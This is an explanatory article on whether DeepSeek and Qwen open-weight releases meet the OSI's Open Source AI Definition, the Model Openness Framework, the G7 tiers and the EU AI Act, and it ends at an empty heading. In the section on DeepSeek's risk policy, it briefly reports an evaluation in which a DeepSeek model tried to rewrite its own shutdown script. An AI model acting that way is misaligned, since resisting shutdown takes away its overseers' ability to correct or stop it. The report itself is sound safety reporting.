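# Open Weights and Open Source: Do DeepSeek and Qwen Releases Meet Open-Source Definitions?

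## What a model release contains, and what DeepSeek and Qwen publish

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are free for anyone to download, run, change and share. Two Chinese developers publish many of the best-known ones: DeepSeek, founded in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen team. Both call their models open source. When DeepSeek (2026) announced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, it put the download links under the heading "Open-source release". Three days later, Brand and Lambert (2026) covered the same model in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, part of a newsletter about "open-weight AI".

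The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, holds that open-source AI must include training code and detailed information about the training data as well as open weights. DeepSeek and Qwen do not publish most of this additional material. *Beyond Transparency Theatre*, a T20 South Africa policy brief for the G20's network of think tanks, therefore welcomes DeepSeek's open weights as progress towards open source, with some way still to go.

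### The parts of a release

A developer makes a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. Along the way the developer accumulates files and knowledge that it can publish or keep:

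- The architecture is the design of the network: how many layers it has and what each one computes. V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only part of the network works on any one token. Of its 552 billion parameters, DeepSeek (2026) gives 8 billion as active for input and 16 billion for output. An outsider who knows the design can write software for the model, or train a new one of the same shape.
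- The weights fill that design with what the model learned. Whoever holds them can run the model privately, fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples), compress it or strip out its refusals. At eight bits per parameter, 552 billion parameters take up about 550 gigabytes, so many people who may download the model have no machine that could run it.
- Inference code loads the weights and computes the output. A short reference version is enough to get correct answers. Speed and cost depend on a much more elaborate production engine.
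- Training code turns data into weights. It includes the filtering of the data, the settings of the learning algorithm and the programs that grade answers during reinforcement learning. An outsider with this code, the data and enough computing power could repeat the training run, or change one ingredient and see what happens.
- With the pretraining data, an outsider could look up whether a test question or a copyrighted book was in the text the model learned from.
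- Post-training data consists of the example conversations, human judgements and practice problems that shaped the assistant's behaviour. Someone who wanted to know why a model refuses a political question would start here.
- Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights from different moments in training. Researchers use them to find out when an ability appears. The American institute Ai2 publishes them for its OLMo models.
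- A technical report explains the method in prose. Other laboratories can borrow its ideas, but they cannot check the account without the code and data.
- The licence sets out what recipients may lawfully do with whatever the developer ships.

### What open source means for software

The free software movement of the 1980s wanted every user to have four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. The OSI took up the same idea in 1998 under the name "open source", wrote ten criteria and began to review licences against them. Licences that exclude certain users or purposes fail. The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 both pass. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, while Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and requires people to mark the files they change.

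The OSI requires source code as well as an approved licence, and defines source code as "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into machine code, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Someone who receives only machine code under an approved licence has permission to change the program but no practical way to do so. A compiled program released under the MIT licence without its source would therefore not be open source. The release would still be legal, because neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 obliges the original publisher to release more than it chooses to.

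The analogy with software leaves open what counts as a model's source code. Training produces weights from data and code, roughly as a compiler produces machine code from source, and nobody can read the weights. That favours treating the data and training code as the source. But people do modify models by working on the weights directly, and hardly anyone would repeat a pretraining run that cost millions of dollars to make a chatbot better at contract law. What people need depends on the change they want to make. Fine-tuning the weights is enough to improve a model's Swahili, but producing a model that never learned from a particular body of text requires the data and the training code.

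### What the two laboratories publish

The table sets three DeepSeek releases beside two from Qwen.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (October 2026) | Qwen3 (April 2025) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, eight sizes | Yes |
| Licence on the weights | MIT | MIT | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
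| Code to run it | Yes, in V3's repository | Yes | Yes, in public libraries | Yes, in public libraries | Yes, in public libraries |
| Training code | No | No | None announced | No | No |
| Pretraining data | No | No | None announced | No | No |
| Post-training data | No | No | None announced | No | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | None announced | No | No |
| Technical report | Yes | Yes | Yes, for V4.1-Flash | Yes | Blog post at launch |

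Both laboratories say a little about their training data. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a public comparison of AI openness, reports that R1's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English and that its post-training used about 1.5 million examples. It found no documentation of either dataset and no code in R1's repository. DeepSeek has written that it trained R1's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", and has described its data more generally as a mix of public information and proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. Both statements give kinds of sources but don't identify any specific source. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes both and gives the company a score of 0 on how it acquires data.

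The Qwen team's technical report of May 2025 gives more detail about method. The team trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including text extracted from scanned documents and text generated by earlier Qwen models. One stage of reinforcement learning used just 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The team did not release these problems with the model, even though such a small file would cost almost nothing to host, so size cannot be the only reason for withholding data.

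### Licences

DeepSeek used to license its code and models separately. It released the code of V2 and V3 under MIT and the models under its own DeepSeek License Agreement, as a contributor to the OSI's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* pointed out. That agreement allowed commercial use but banned certain uses, including military use, and required anyone who passed on a modified model to pass on the restrictions too. It also excluded the training data: "The Data is not licensed under this License." A model released on these terms counts as "weights available", which is less open than "open weights".

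DeepSeek changed this with R1. Its release notes of 20 January 2025 put the code and models under the MIT license and allowed customers to train other models on R1's output. DeepSeek released an updated V3 under MIT that March. The pages for V4.1-Flash and its October update are both tagged MIT.

OSAI Index mistakenly lists R1 under the old DeepSeek License Agreement. On R1's own page, DeepSeek tagged the model as MIT and added the licence file on the day of release. DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, which did have the custom licence, and the auditors probably carried it over. DeepSeek also released six small models alongside R1, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The ones that started from Llama are an exception, because they remain subject to the terms of Meta, Llama's developer.

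Alibaba chooses a licence for each Qwen model separately. In September 2024 it released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0. The 3-billion-parameter model had a research licence that barred commercial use, and the 72-billion-parameter model had a "Qwen licence" that required any company with more than 100 million monthly users to ask Alibaba for permission. The Qwen2.5 family therefore included both open-weights and weights-available models. Alibaba released all eight sizes of Qwen3 under Apache 2.0.

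Alibaba still withheld some weights. For Qwen3's 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter models, it published the finished assistants but not the base models. Outsiders can therefore adjust Alibaba's post-training but cannot start from the base and do their own. Alibaba has never offered Qwen3-Max, a model from September 2025 with over a trillion parameters, for download; customers use it through Alibaba's online service. Whether Qwen is open source thus depends on the model, even for someone who only cares about weights.

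### Infrastructure code

In February 2025 DeepSeek held what it called Open Source Week. According to ITPro, the company promised five code repositories, which it described as "humble building blocks in our online service". The best known are these:

- FlashMLA speeds up attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, on Nvidia chips.
- DeepEP moves data between chips when the experts of a mixture-of-experts model sit on different machines.
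- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of eight-bit numbers, the operation that takes up most of a model's computing time.
- 3FS is a file system that lets thousands of machines read from shared fast disks.

DeepSeek used several of these tools in training as well as in serving customers, but they are general-purpose infrastructure rather than the training code for a particular model. Another laboratory can use DeepGEMM to train an entirely different model. The repositories do not contain the data mix, training schedule or reward programs that produced R1, so a team could use the tools to train faster but could not learn from them how to make R1.

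The same goes for DeepInfer, the inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips that DeepSeek published on 2 December 2026. The code has handled live traffic for V4.1 Flash, but in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, an expert told *Science and Technology Daily* reporter 崔 (2026) that parts of the full online service, including the distributed cache and load balancing between copies of the model, are not yet public. DeepSeek had earlier considered opening its whole internal engine but decided against it, citing "several challenges", a phrase that another contributor to *DeepSeek-R1* quoted.

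### How Chinese writers use the term

*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, published in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, on 27 November 2026, says explicitly that open source in AI, unlike in software, "primarily refers to 'open weights'". It gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls open-source because the developer, Moonshot AI, released the full weights. It also cites a government figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese "open-source large models".

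Chinese usage makes it easy to conflate open weights with open source. DeepSeek calls its approach *kaiyuan quanzhong*, literally "open-source weights", which English-language outlets translate as "open weights". Chinese journalists use the verb *kaiyuan*, "to open-source", for publishing both weights and code, so a Chinese reader who sees the word in a headline about DeepSeek has little reason to expect training data.

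This weakens the charge of openwashing (calling a product open while withholding what the word usually promises), at least for announcements in Chinese. It is a weaker defence of DeepSeek's English release notes, which called R1 a "fully open-source model" although the term "open-weight" was available. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, calls R1 "open-weight" and explains in one sentence that anyone with enough computing power can download and use such a model. The loose usage began outside China. Meta called Llama open source even though its licence restricted the largest companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama.

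### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages serious risks from its models. The document was gone from the company's website the next day, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The article relies on copies readers had saved and gives no reason for the removal. The following account is based on press reports, and it is uncertain whether the policy is in force.

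DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights in the summary, with conditions. It assesses the risks of releasing weights separately from those of its website and paid interface, because downloaded weights do not include the safety filters on its servers. Every model it plans to release for download must be tested without those filters in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

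DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each area. The technology reporter 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of them:

- At L1 the model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release it after ordinary assessment.
- At L2 it matches or beats that model but trails the overall frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to defined danger thresholds, apply safeguards and consider a staged release.
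- At L3 it matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not release the weights unless the analysis leaves a safety margin, which the company documents internally.

ChinaTechNews writes that the two channels need "separate approvals". The Chinese accounts, which are more exact, describe separate assessments. The business reporter 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, specifies that weight releases at L2 and above need the consent of an internal ethics committee of at least seven people. Either way, DeepSeek could sell online access to a model without offering it for download, as Alibaba already does with Qwen3-Max.

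In the summary, DeepSeek also undertakes to publish a model card (a short standard description) with every general-purpose model, including an account of the pretraining and post-training data and of the personal information in them. It does not promise to publish the data itself or the training code. The safeguards it lists for weight releases include licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. The MIT licence has no such terms. ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to stay with MIT, in which case the restrictions would have to be in a separate document. If DeepSeek wrote them into the licence, its new models would again be weights available, as V3 was in 2024.

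## The Open Source AI Definition applied to DeepSeek and Qwen

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, or OSAID, in October 2024. In it the OSI carries over the four freedoms of free software and the rule about source code. People must receive the "preferred form to make modifications" to an AI system, which for machine learning has three parts:

- Data information is an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must include (1) a complete description of all the data, even data the developer cannot share, covering where it came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it; (2) a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it; and (3) a list of all data obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and where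 to get that.
- Code means the complete source code for training and running the system. It has to specify fully how the developer processed and filtered the data and how the training went, including the settings.
- Parameters are the weights and other configuration values. The OSI mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include, so a release without them can still pass.

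The Open Source AI Definition requires an OSI-approved licence for code and "OSI-approved terms" for data information and parameters. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights, so a licence may be the wrong legal instrument for them.

Under the OSAID, a developer who calls only its weights open source must still supply the data information and code used to produce them. DeepSeek's Chinese name for its approach, literally "open-source weights", is therefore a stronger claim by the OSI's standard than the English "open weights".

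### Whether the data itself must be published

The OSI has been unclear about this. In the definition it requires a description and two lists. But in the Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*, the preferred form includes "All legally shareable data used in the training process." The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* has the same wording and divides training data into four classes:

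- Open data, which anyone may copy and reshare. The developer must share it.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must say where to find it.
- Obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps by paying. Again the developer must say where.
- Unshareable data, such as patient records. The developer must describe it so well that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

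The difference matters for data like the 3,995 practice problems that Alibaba used in training Qwen3. Alibaba could describe the problems without publishing them under the definition's text, but would have to publish them under the OSI's later explanation, assuming it holds the rights. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source offices in organisations, took the stricter view in a training session, summarising the data rule as a complete list plus "the actual dataset, when allowed".

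The drafting history does not settle the matter. Draft 0.0.8 required that a skilled person be able to recreate the system "using the same or similar data". The OSI dropped those words from version 1.0 and never defined "substantially equivalent". Since the explanations are only commentary, the definition's text presumably governs where the two differ. The test below follows the text, which is more lenient.

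### The two models, requirement by requirement

The Qwen model in the table is Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in 2026.

| Requirement | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description of the training data | Partial: kinds of text, main languages and total size, but no named sources | Partial at best: Alibaba's report on the older Qwen3 gives kinds of text and total size, but no named sources |
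| List of publicly available data | Fail: no list | Fail: no list |
| List of data obtainable from third parties | Fail: DeepSeek mentions outside suppliers in general terms and names none | Fail: no list |
| Code for processing data and training | Fail: only general-purpose tools | Fail: only some fine-tuning examples, published for an older model |
| Code for running the model | Pass: MIT | Pass: works with public open-source libraries |
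| Parameters | Pass: MIT | Pass: Apache 2.0 |

The OSI requires all the elements, so neither model is open-source AI.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) audited DeepSeek in the week of R1's release for the European Open Source AI Index, the public comparison that also has an entry on R1. In the repository for R1's base model they found code for loading and compressing the model, and "not much else". DeepSeek's paper on its first language model mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but the auditors could not tell what data the later models were trained on. DeepSeek had described how it removed duplicates and selected text, but too abstractly for anyone to repeat the work. The auditors credited DeepSeek with documenting the architecture well, and concluded that its models were "at best 'open weights'". They also repeated the index's mistake about R1's licence, but this does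 not affect their conclusion, which is based on the missing data and code.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse suspected a commercial motive. If DeepSeek's main advantage is a carefully selected dataset, it can publish its methods without much fear that a competitor will catch up.

DeepSeek has disclosed a little more since then. In the expanded version of its R1 paper, it says it did not deliberately include synthetic text in the base model's training data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for disclosing which models had generated its post-training data, but none for disclosure about its public datasets, web crawler or licensed sources. A GitHub user had asked for the crawler's name and got no answer.

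The technical report for the next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes training in great detail but spends only about two paragraphs on data. For the smaller of the two V4 models, it gives the optimiser, the batch size (75.5 million tokens for most of the run) and the learning rate (held at 0.00027, then lowered to a tenth of that). The OSI wants these settings, but the report gives them in prose, without the code that used them. DeepSeek started from V3's pretraining data and enlarged it to more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It filtered out mass-produced pages and favoured scientific papers and technical reports. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* noted that the report names no datasets or licence sources. Because V4's data builds on V3's, which DeepSeek never listed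 either, an outsider would have to reconstruct both.

In its V4 model card, DeepSeek again mentions data licensed from other companies without naming them. DeepSeek would have to name those suppliers in the OSI's third-party list if they would sell the same data to anyone else, or fully describe the data if they would not. The card includes neither the names nor a full description. DeepSeek has also published a summary of V4's training data under the European Union's AI Act, which AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* graded D+ for both transparency and usefulness. AIAL lists no summary for any Qwen model.

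Alibaba's record is similar. The European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B* lists the data for that reasoning model, released in March 2025, as "not specified or documented" and its training code as sparse. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* identifies the Qwen3 technical report as the most relevant document on how Alibaba acquires data, but still scores the company 0 on that question. On the page for Qwen3.6-27B, the Qwen team states that the repository contains weights and configuration files, and accurately calls the model "open-weight".

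Abdullahi reports in *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 but put limits in the licence of the larger Max model. The Max licence requires companies to pay once they are successful enough. These licensing terms make the Max model fail the definition's parameters requirement as well.

### Who has given a verdict

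Nobody has officially ruled on whether DeepSeek or Qwen models meet the Open Source AI Definition. The OSI reviews licences and other legal terms, but says in its FAQ that it "will not validate or review individual AI systems", just as it does not review individual software projects. While drafting the definition, volunteers tried it out on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI says these results "are not certifications of any kind".

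Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, is the closest precedent for Qwen. Mistral had released the model's weights under Apache 2.0, but this permissive licence did not make up for the missing components.

Informal verdicts on R1 agree that it does not meet the definition. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, wrote soon after the release that R1 was not open source, and reported that an analyst for the OSI had confirmed it did not meet the definition. In the OSI's own forum, one contributor to the thread on R1 took it as given that the model "is not Open Source AI" and praised DeepSeek's infrastructure code instead. Another pointed out that R1's MIT licence does not mean it meets the definition. I have found no comparable OSI statement about a particular Qwen model, but the same requirements apply.

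### Fine-tuning and the preferred form

The argument against calling these models open source has three premises:

1. Something is open source only if people receive it in the preferred form for modification.
2. For a model, that form includes data information and training code.
3. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not publish complete data information or training code.

The table supports the claim about what the companies publish. Both sides generally accept the rule about the preferred form for making modifications, but they disagree about whether that form includes data information and training code.

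Defenders of the open-source label say that people modify a model by fine-tuning its weights. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, counts more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Their makers did not need Alibaba's pretraining data. DeepSeek itself made R1 by further training the weights of V3-Base. On this view, weights under an open licence are already the preferred form for modifying a model, and anyone who starts again from the data is making a new model.

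The OSI accepts much of this. It writes in its FAQ that researchers do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model. The volunteers who studied existing systems for the OSI thought that the code for training and data processing mattered more than access to the data. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that Thierry Carrez, vice chair of the OSI's board, went further in a public question session. He said that if only a handful of companies and governments can afford to rebuild models, then rebuilding is not a practical goal for open-source AI. In the article's comments, one reader objected that people can already rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and another that few people had computers and compilers when open source began.

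Critics usually reply to the defenders that people can modify a compiled program too. Hobbyists patch old games with access only to the machine code, and this does not make the games open source. Spending millions to compile a program would not make it open source either.

DeepSeek's own practice also supports the OSI's position. To make V4, DeepSeek started with V3's pretraining data, added to it, changed the filters, kept most of the processing and trained a new model. Fine-tuning the old weights would not have produced V4. For a change that large, DeepSeek's preferred form for making modifications was the data and the code, which outsiders don't have.

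Both analogies have limits. People patch machine code when they can't get the source, whereas DeepSeek's engineers fine-tune weights even though they have everything else. Someone with R1's weights is also much better off than someone with a compiled program. Training data is an imperfect match for source code too, though a closer one than weights, which nobody can read. As the OSI notes, developers can read the Linux kernel's source and reliably rebuild the program from it, while even a model's creators find it hard to repeat a training run.

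The preferred form therefore depends on the change, and the OSI says everyone should have the same ability to modify a system as its original developer. The disputed premise holds by that standard, because DeepSeek can change its models by either route and everyone else has only one. Requiring open source to allow only the most common changes would be a lower standard than the OSI applies to software, and I think it needs a better justification than the price of computing.

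### The objection that the definition is too weak

Others think the OSI asks for too little. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He argued that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense. He accused the OSI of giving in to companies that want both secrecy and the open-source label, and proposed calling models with secret training data "open weights".

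Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, replied under the post that Meta was vehemently opposing the definition. He also denied that it allowed secret data or mechanisms, saying that developers must release all their code and all the data they can legally share. He was right about mechanisms, because the code requirement is strict. Schneier had a point about data, because developers may withhold what they cannot share, and the requirement to share the rest appears in the OSI's explanations but not in the definition.

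The OSI makes the exception mainly because it believes a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Hospitals could not build it from patient records, and developers could not use much of the text that they may legally train on but not redistribute. European Union law, for example, permits text and data mining of copyrighted works but not their redistribution, according to an article on All Things Open, the website of an open-source conference. The OSI adds that a dataset in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another.

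The exception would help DeepSeek only a little. DeepSeek could probably withhold the e-books it used for V3, many of which are presumably under copyright, but it would still have to say which books they were and how it got them. That may be the harder requirement for a company worried about lawsuits, and it is one reason to doubt that the OSAID is as lenient toward industry as Schneier suggests.

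### The OSI's authority

Some critics question whether the OSI is entitled to decide what counts as open source. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell objects to the words "OSI-approved" in the OSAID. In *Open Source When We Say So*, he notes that the older definition for software never mentioned the OSI, so a program under a new licence was open source if the licence was free enough, even if the OSI hadn't approved it. Under the OSAID, a model with complete data, code and weights would fail until the OSI approved its terms. This requirement doesn't affect R1 or Qwen3.6-27B, because the OSI approved their licences long ago.

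The OSI had also lost some goodwill among software developers. At the session Brockmeier attended, the day after the launch, board member Tracy Hinds acknowledged that people in the community felt let down. Another member, Sayeed Choudhury, called the text "a stable definition" but said "it's not permanent".

In July 2026, OpenUK concluded that the definition "did not gain support". It counted endorsements from 25 organisations and 170 individuals, and observed that few developers were among them and that many endorsers had helped write the text. OpenUK was already involved in this dispute. It had partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, and it prefers to grade a model's components separately. Even so, the number of endorsers is low for a standard meant to cover a whole industry.

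The Open Source Initiative's list does include well-known organizations such as Mozilla, the Linux company SUSE and EleutherAI, the non-profit that trained Pythia. Some of the statements on it are cautious. Bloomberg supports the OSI's "initial efforts to begin establishing a clearer definition". Germany's Open Source Business Alliance would have preferred fully open data but accepts that this is not always practical. Emily Chen of Kaiyuanshe, a Chinese open-source community and the OSI's first member in China, endorsed the release candidate, a draft that came shortly before version 1.0.

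Low support limits what the OSI can do about how R1 and Qwen3.6-27B score, though it does not change the scores. The OSI has no trademark on "open source", so it cannot legally stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from using the term. Board member Pamela Chestek told the same audience that the OSI relies mostly on "communal shaming".

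## The Model Openness Framework and other measures of openness

Under the Open Source AI Definition a model either qualifies or fails, so DeepSeek-R1 fails alongside models that nobody outside their developer can download. Other bodies have tried to distinguish between the models that fail. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), written for the Linux Foundation, separates two things people mean by "open". Completeness measures how many of the components created during a model's development the developer has published. Openness is whether each of those components carries a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Bare weights under the MIT licence are therefore open but very incomplete, and a thoroughly documented, nearly complete model is not open if only researchers may use it.

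The Model Openness Framework (MOF) has 17 components, three of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026) describes the current version. Le Hors, an IBM engineer, co-wrote the framework and co-chairs the Linux Foundation group responsible for it.

| Class | Required components | What recipients can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use the model, fine-tune it, build products |
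| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus training code, inference code, evaluation code and evaluation data | Understand the training process, check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, data preprocessing code and intermediate checkpoints | Audit the whole process, reproduce a similar model |

A data card is a short summary of a dataset: what it contains, how the developer collected it and what it is for.

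One missing component bars a release from a class, and a component under a restrictive licence counts as missing, except that Class I accepts datasets under any licence or none. If a developer withholds only the training code, a Class II release drops to Class III. A release that lacks a component required for Class III gets no class, and White and colleagues say that nobody should call it open. They borrowed this rule from open-source software, which has no partly open category. The classes measure how complete an open release is, and White and colleagues reject the idea that they measure degrees of openness.

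### Software licences on weights

DeepSeek's MIT licence and Alibaba's Apache 2.0 both count as open licences under the Model Openness Framework, but White and colleagues doubt that either suits weights, which they regard as data. Most permissive software licences do not mention data or explicitly permit people to change and redistribute a model's parameters. A developer could in theory use that gap to demand royalties once many people depended on the model. White and colleagues call this an untested grey area and recommend an open-data licence, CDLA-Permissive-2.0.

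Le Hors requires an open licence for every component but only recommends one suited to the component's type, so ignoring the recommendation does not affect a model's class. The danger also looks small for R1, because DeepSeek announced that the MIT licence covered the model itself and would struggle to argue later that people had no permission to use it.

### Classifying DeepSeek-R1

Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*, a newsletter article, reports that the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Tool puts R1 in Class III. The tool is a website that applies the framework. Going through the required components gives a less certain result:

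| Class III component | What DeepSeek published for R1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, as open-source code | Code in V3's repository, under MIT | Pass |
| Final weights | Weights under MIT, without the optimiser state | Pass, with a doubt |
| Technical report or research paper | The R1 paper, in an MIT-licensed repository | Pass |
| Evaluation results | Benchmark scores in the paper | Pass |
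| Model card | A basic summary | Pass, barely |
| Data card | No separate document | Disputed |

The optimiser state is the running totals that the learning algorithm keeps during training, and an outsider would need it to resume the run smoothly. White and colleagues require it "when applicable" but don't explain when that is. Large laboratories rarely publish it, so a strict reading would exclude most well-known open-weight models on this point alone.

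The data card is the bigger problem for R1. The European auditors at OSAI Index found no data sheet, which is a longer document, though this does not prove that R1 lacks a data card. They also found that the data was undocumented and that the model card lacked detail, with no information on intended uses, biases or risks.

On a strict reading, then, R1 belongs to no class. A lenient reader could disagree on two grounds. First, White and colleagues let developers combine components, so a few sentences about data in a technical report could serve as the data card, especially since they list only what a card "should" contain, not what it "must". Second, they write in their instructions for classifying a model that it meets Class III "at a minimum when using open licenses". That line contradicts their rule about missing components, but someone who followed it would put R1 in Class III without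 looking for a data card.

The tool makes the lenient result easy to get. Users choose a licence for each component from a menu, and the tool treats a blank field as an unpublished component. No central authority checks the entries, although anyone can dispute one. Whoever registered R1 presumably chose a licence for the data card, and the tool cannot assess the card's quality.

The strict reading fits the framework's purpose better. White and colleagues want people to learn about the nature of the training data from a Class III release, and Le Hors now says completeness requires every element to be "thorough" and "self-contained". Scattered sentences about web pages and e-books don't meet either requirement. DeepSeek could easily settle the matter by describing the training data in every model card. It committed to this in its risk policy, but it is unclear whether that policy is in force.

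Class II is out of reach on either reading, because DeepSeek has not published R1's training code.

Qwen's Apache-licensed models are in a similar position. The European Open Source AI Index found no data sheet for QwQ-32B and found that its model card consists mainly of instructions for use. Qwen3's technical report has more information about data than the R1 paper, which helps its case under the lenient reading. Qwen3.5 was released with only a blog post, so at launch it arguably lacked a technical report too. The restricted models, such as Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3.8-Max, don't qualify for any class under either reading.

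### Where the framework and the OSAID disagree

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records that it cannot publish, but releases the weights, all the code, the evaluation data and a full description of the records. The model meets the Open Source AI Definition, which makes an exception for such data. It reaches only Class II under the MOF, because Class I requires the datasets themselves. White and colleagues ask developers to document any privacy limits on sharing, but they do not waive the requirement. Even if the hospital had trained on public text and published it, the model could miss Class I without intermediate checkpoints, which the OSI treats as optional.

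Conversely, a release could reach Class II without meeting the OSI's definition. Its developer could publish a one-page data card and withhold the code that filtered the data, since preprocessing code belongs to Class I. The OSI would require both that code and a complete description of the data. Class II therefore does not mean "nearly open source" by the OSI's definition, and neither standard includes all of the other's requirements.

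### The G7's four tiers

The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding text on these terms in Paris on 29 May. They call openness a spectrum and ask anyone who describes an AI model as open to state which components are available. They define four tiers, all free of charge:

- Open Source AI with Open Data comes with weights, the code to run it, training code and all the training data, under an open-source licence.
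- Open Source AI is the same, except that the developer may withhold data where sharing is legally or technically impossible. It must then describe that data in detail.
- Open Weights AI comes with weights and the code to run it, under an open-source licence.
- Weights Available AI comes with the same two components under a licence that restricts use, for instance by purpose, region or commercial scale.

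The G7 ministers took their wording on data information almost verbatim from the OSI. But while the OSAID lets a developer describe data instead of publishing it, the G7 text requires publication unless there is a legal or technical obstacle. Alibaba would therefore have to release the 3,995 practice problems it used for Qwen3, assuming it has the rights, because wanting to keep them from competitors is not such an obstacle.

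The exception is still open to dispute. A company that buys data under a contract forbidding redistribution has made sharing legally impossible by its own choice. The ministers also do not say how large a dataset must be before sharing it becomes technically impossible. The glossary entry on data information reads "must should include", as though the drafters had not decided how binding to make it.

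DeepSeek and Qwen models are easier to place here than in the MOF because the lower tiers don't require any documentation, including a data card. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 35B A3B are Open Weights AI. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists the last two under the MIT and Apache licenses, respectively, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* and *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. The original DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3.8-Max are Weights Available AI. Qwen3-Max has no tier because customers can only use it online.

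Journalists and analysts often use terms for openness more loosely. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, ranks Qwen3.8-Max second in capability "among open-weights models", although the model's licence requires successful companies to pay.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act uses a much weaker test to decide which legal duties apply. Article 53, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. It may keep the training data and training code secret, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, like the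 V4 summary that AIAL graded D+.

The European Open Source AI Index warned that the Act left openness undefined, so a developer might claim the exemption by openly licensing a single component. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly addressed this. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires large users to get separate permission, and the developer may not charge for the model itself. These conditions exclude Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3.8-Max, but R1 and the Apache-licensed Qwen models meet them. The EU's legal standard for open source is thus close to the G7's category of open weights.

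The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, one pass through 32 trillion tokens of pretraining data gives about 9.4 × 10^24, or 6% below the threshold, before any post-training. A somewhat larger successor could fall outside the exemption even under the same MIT licence.

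### Two scored indexes

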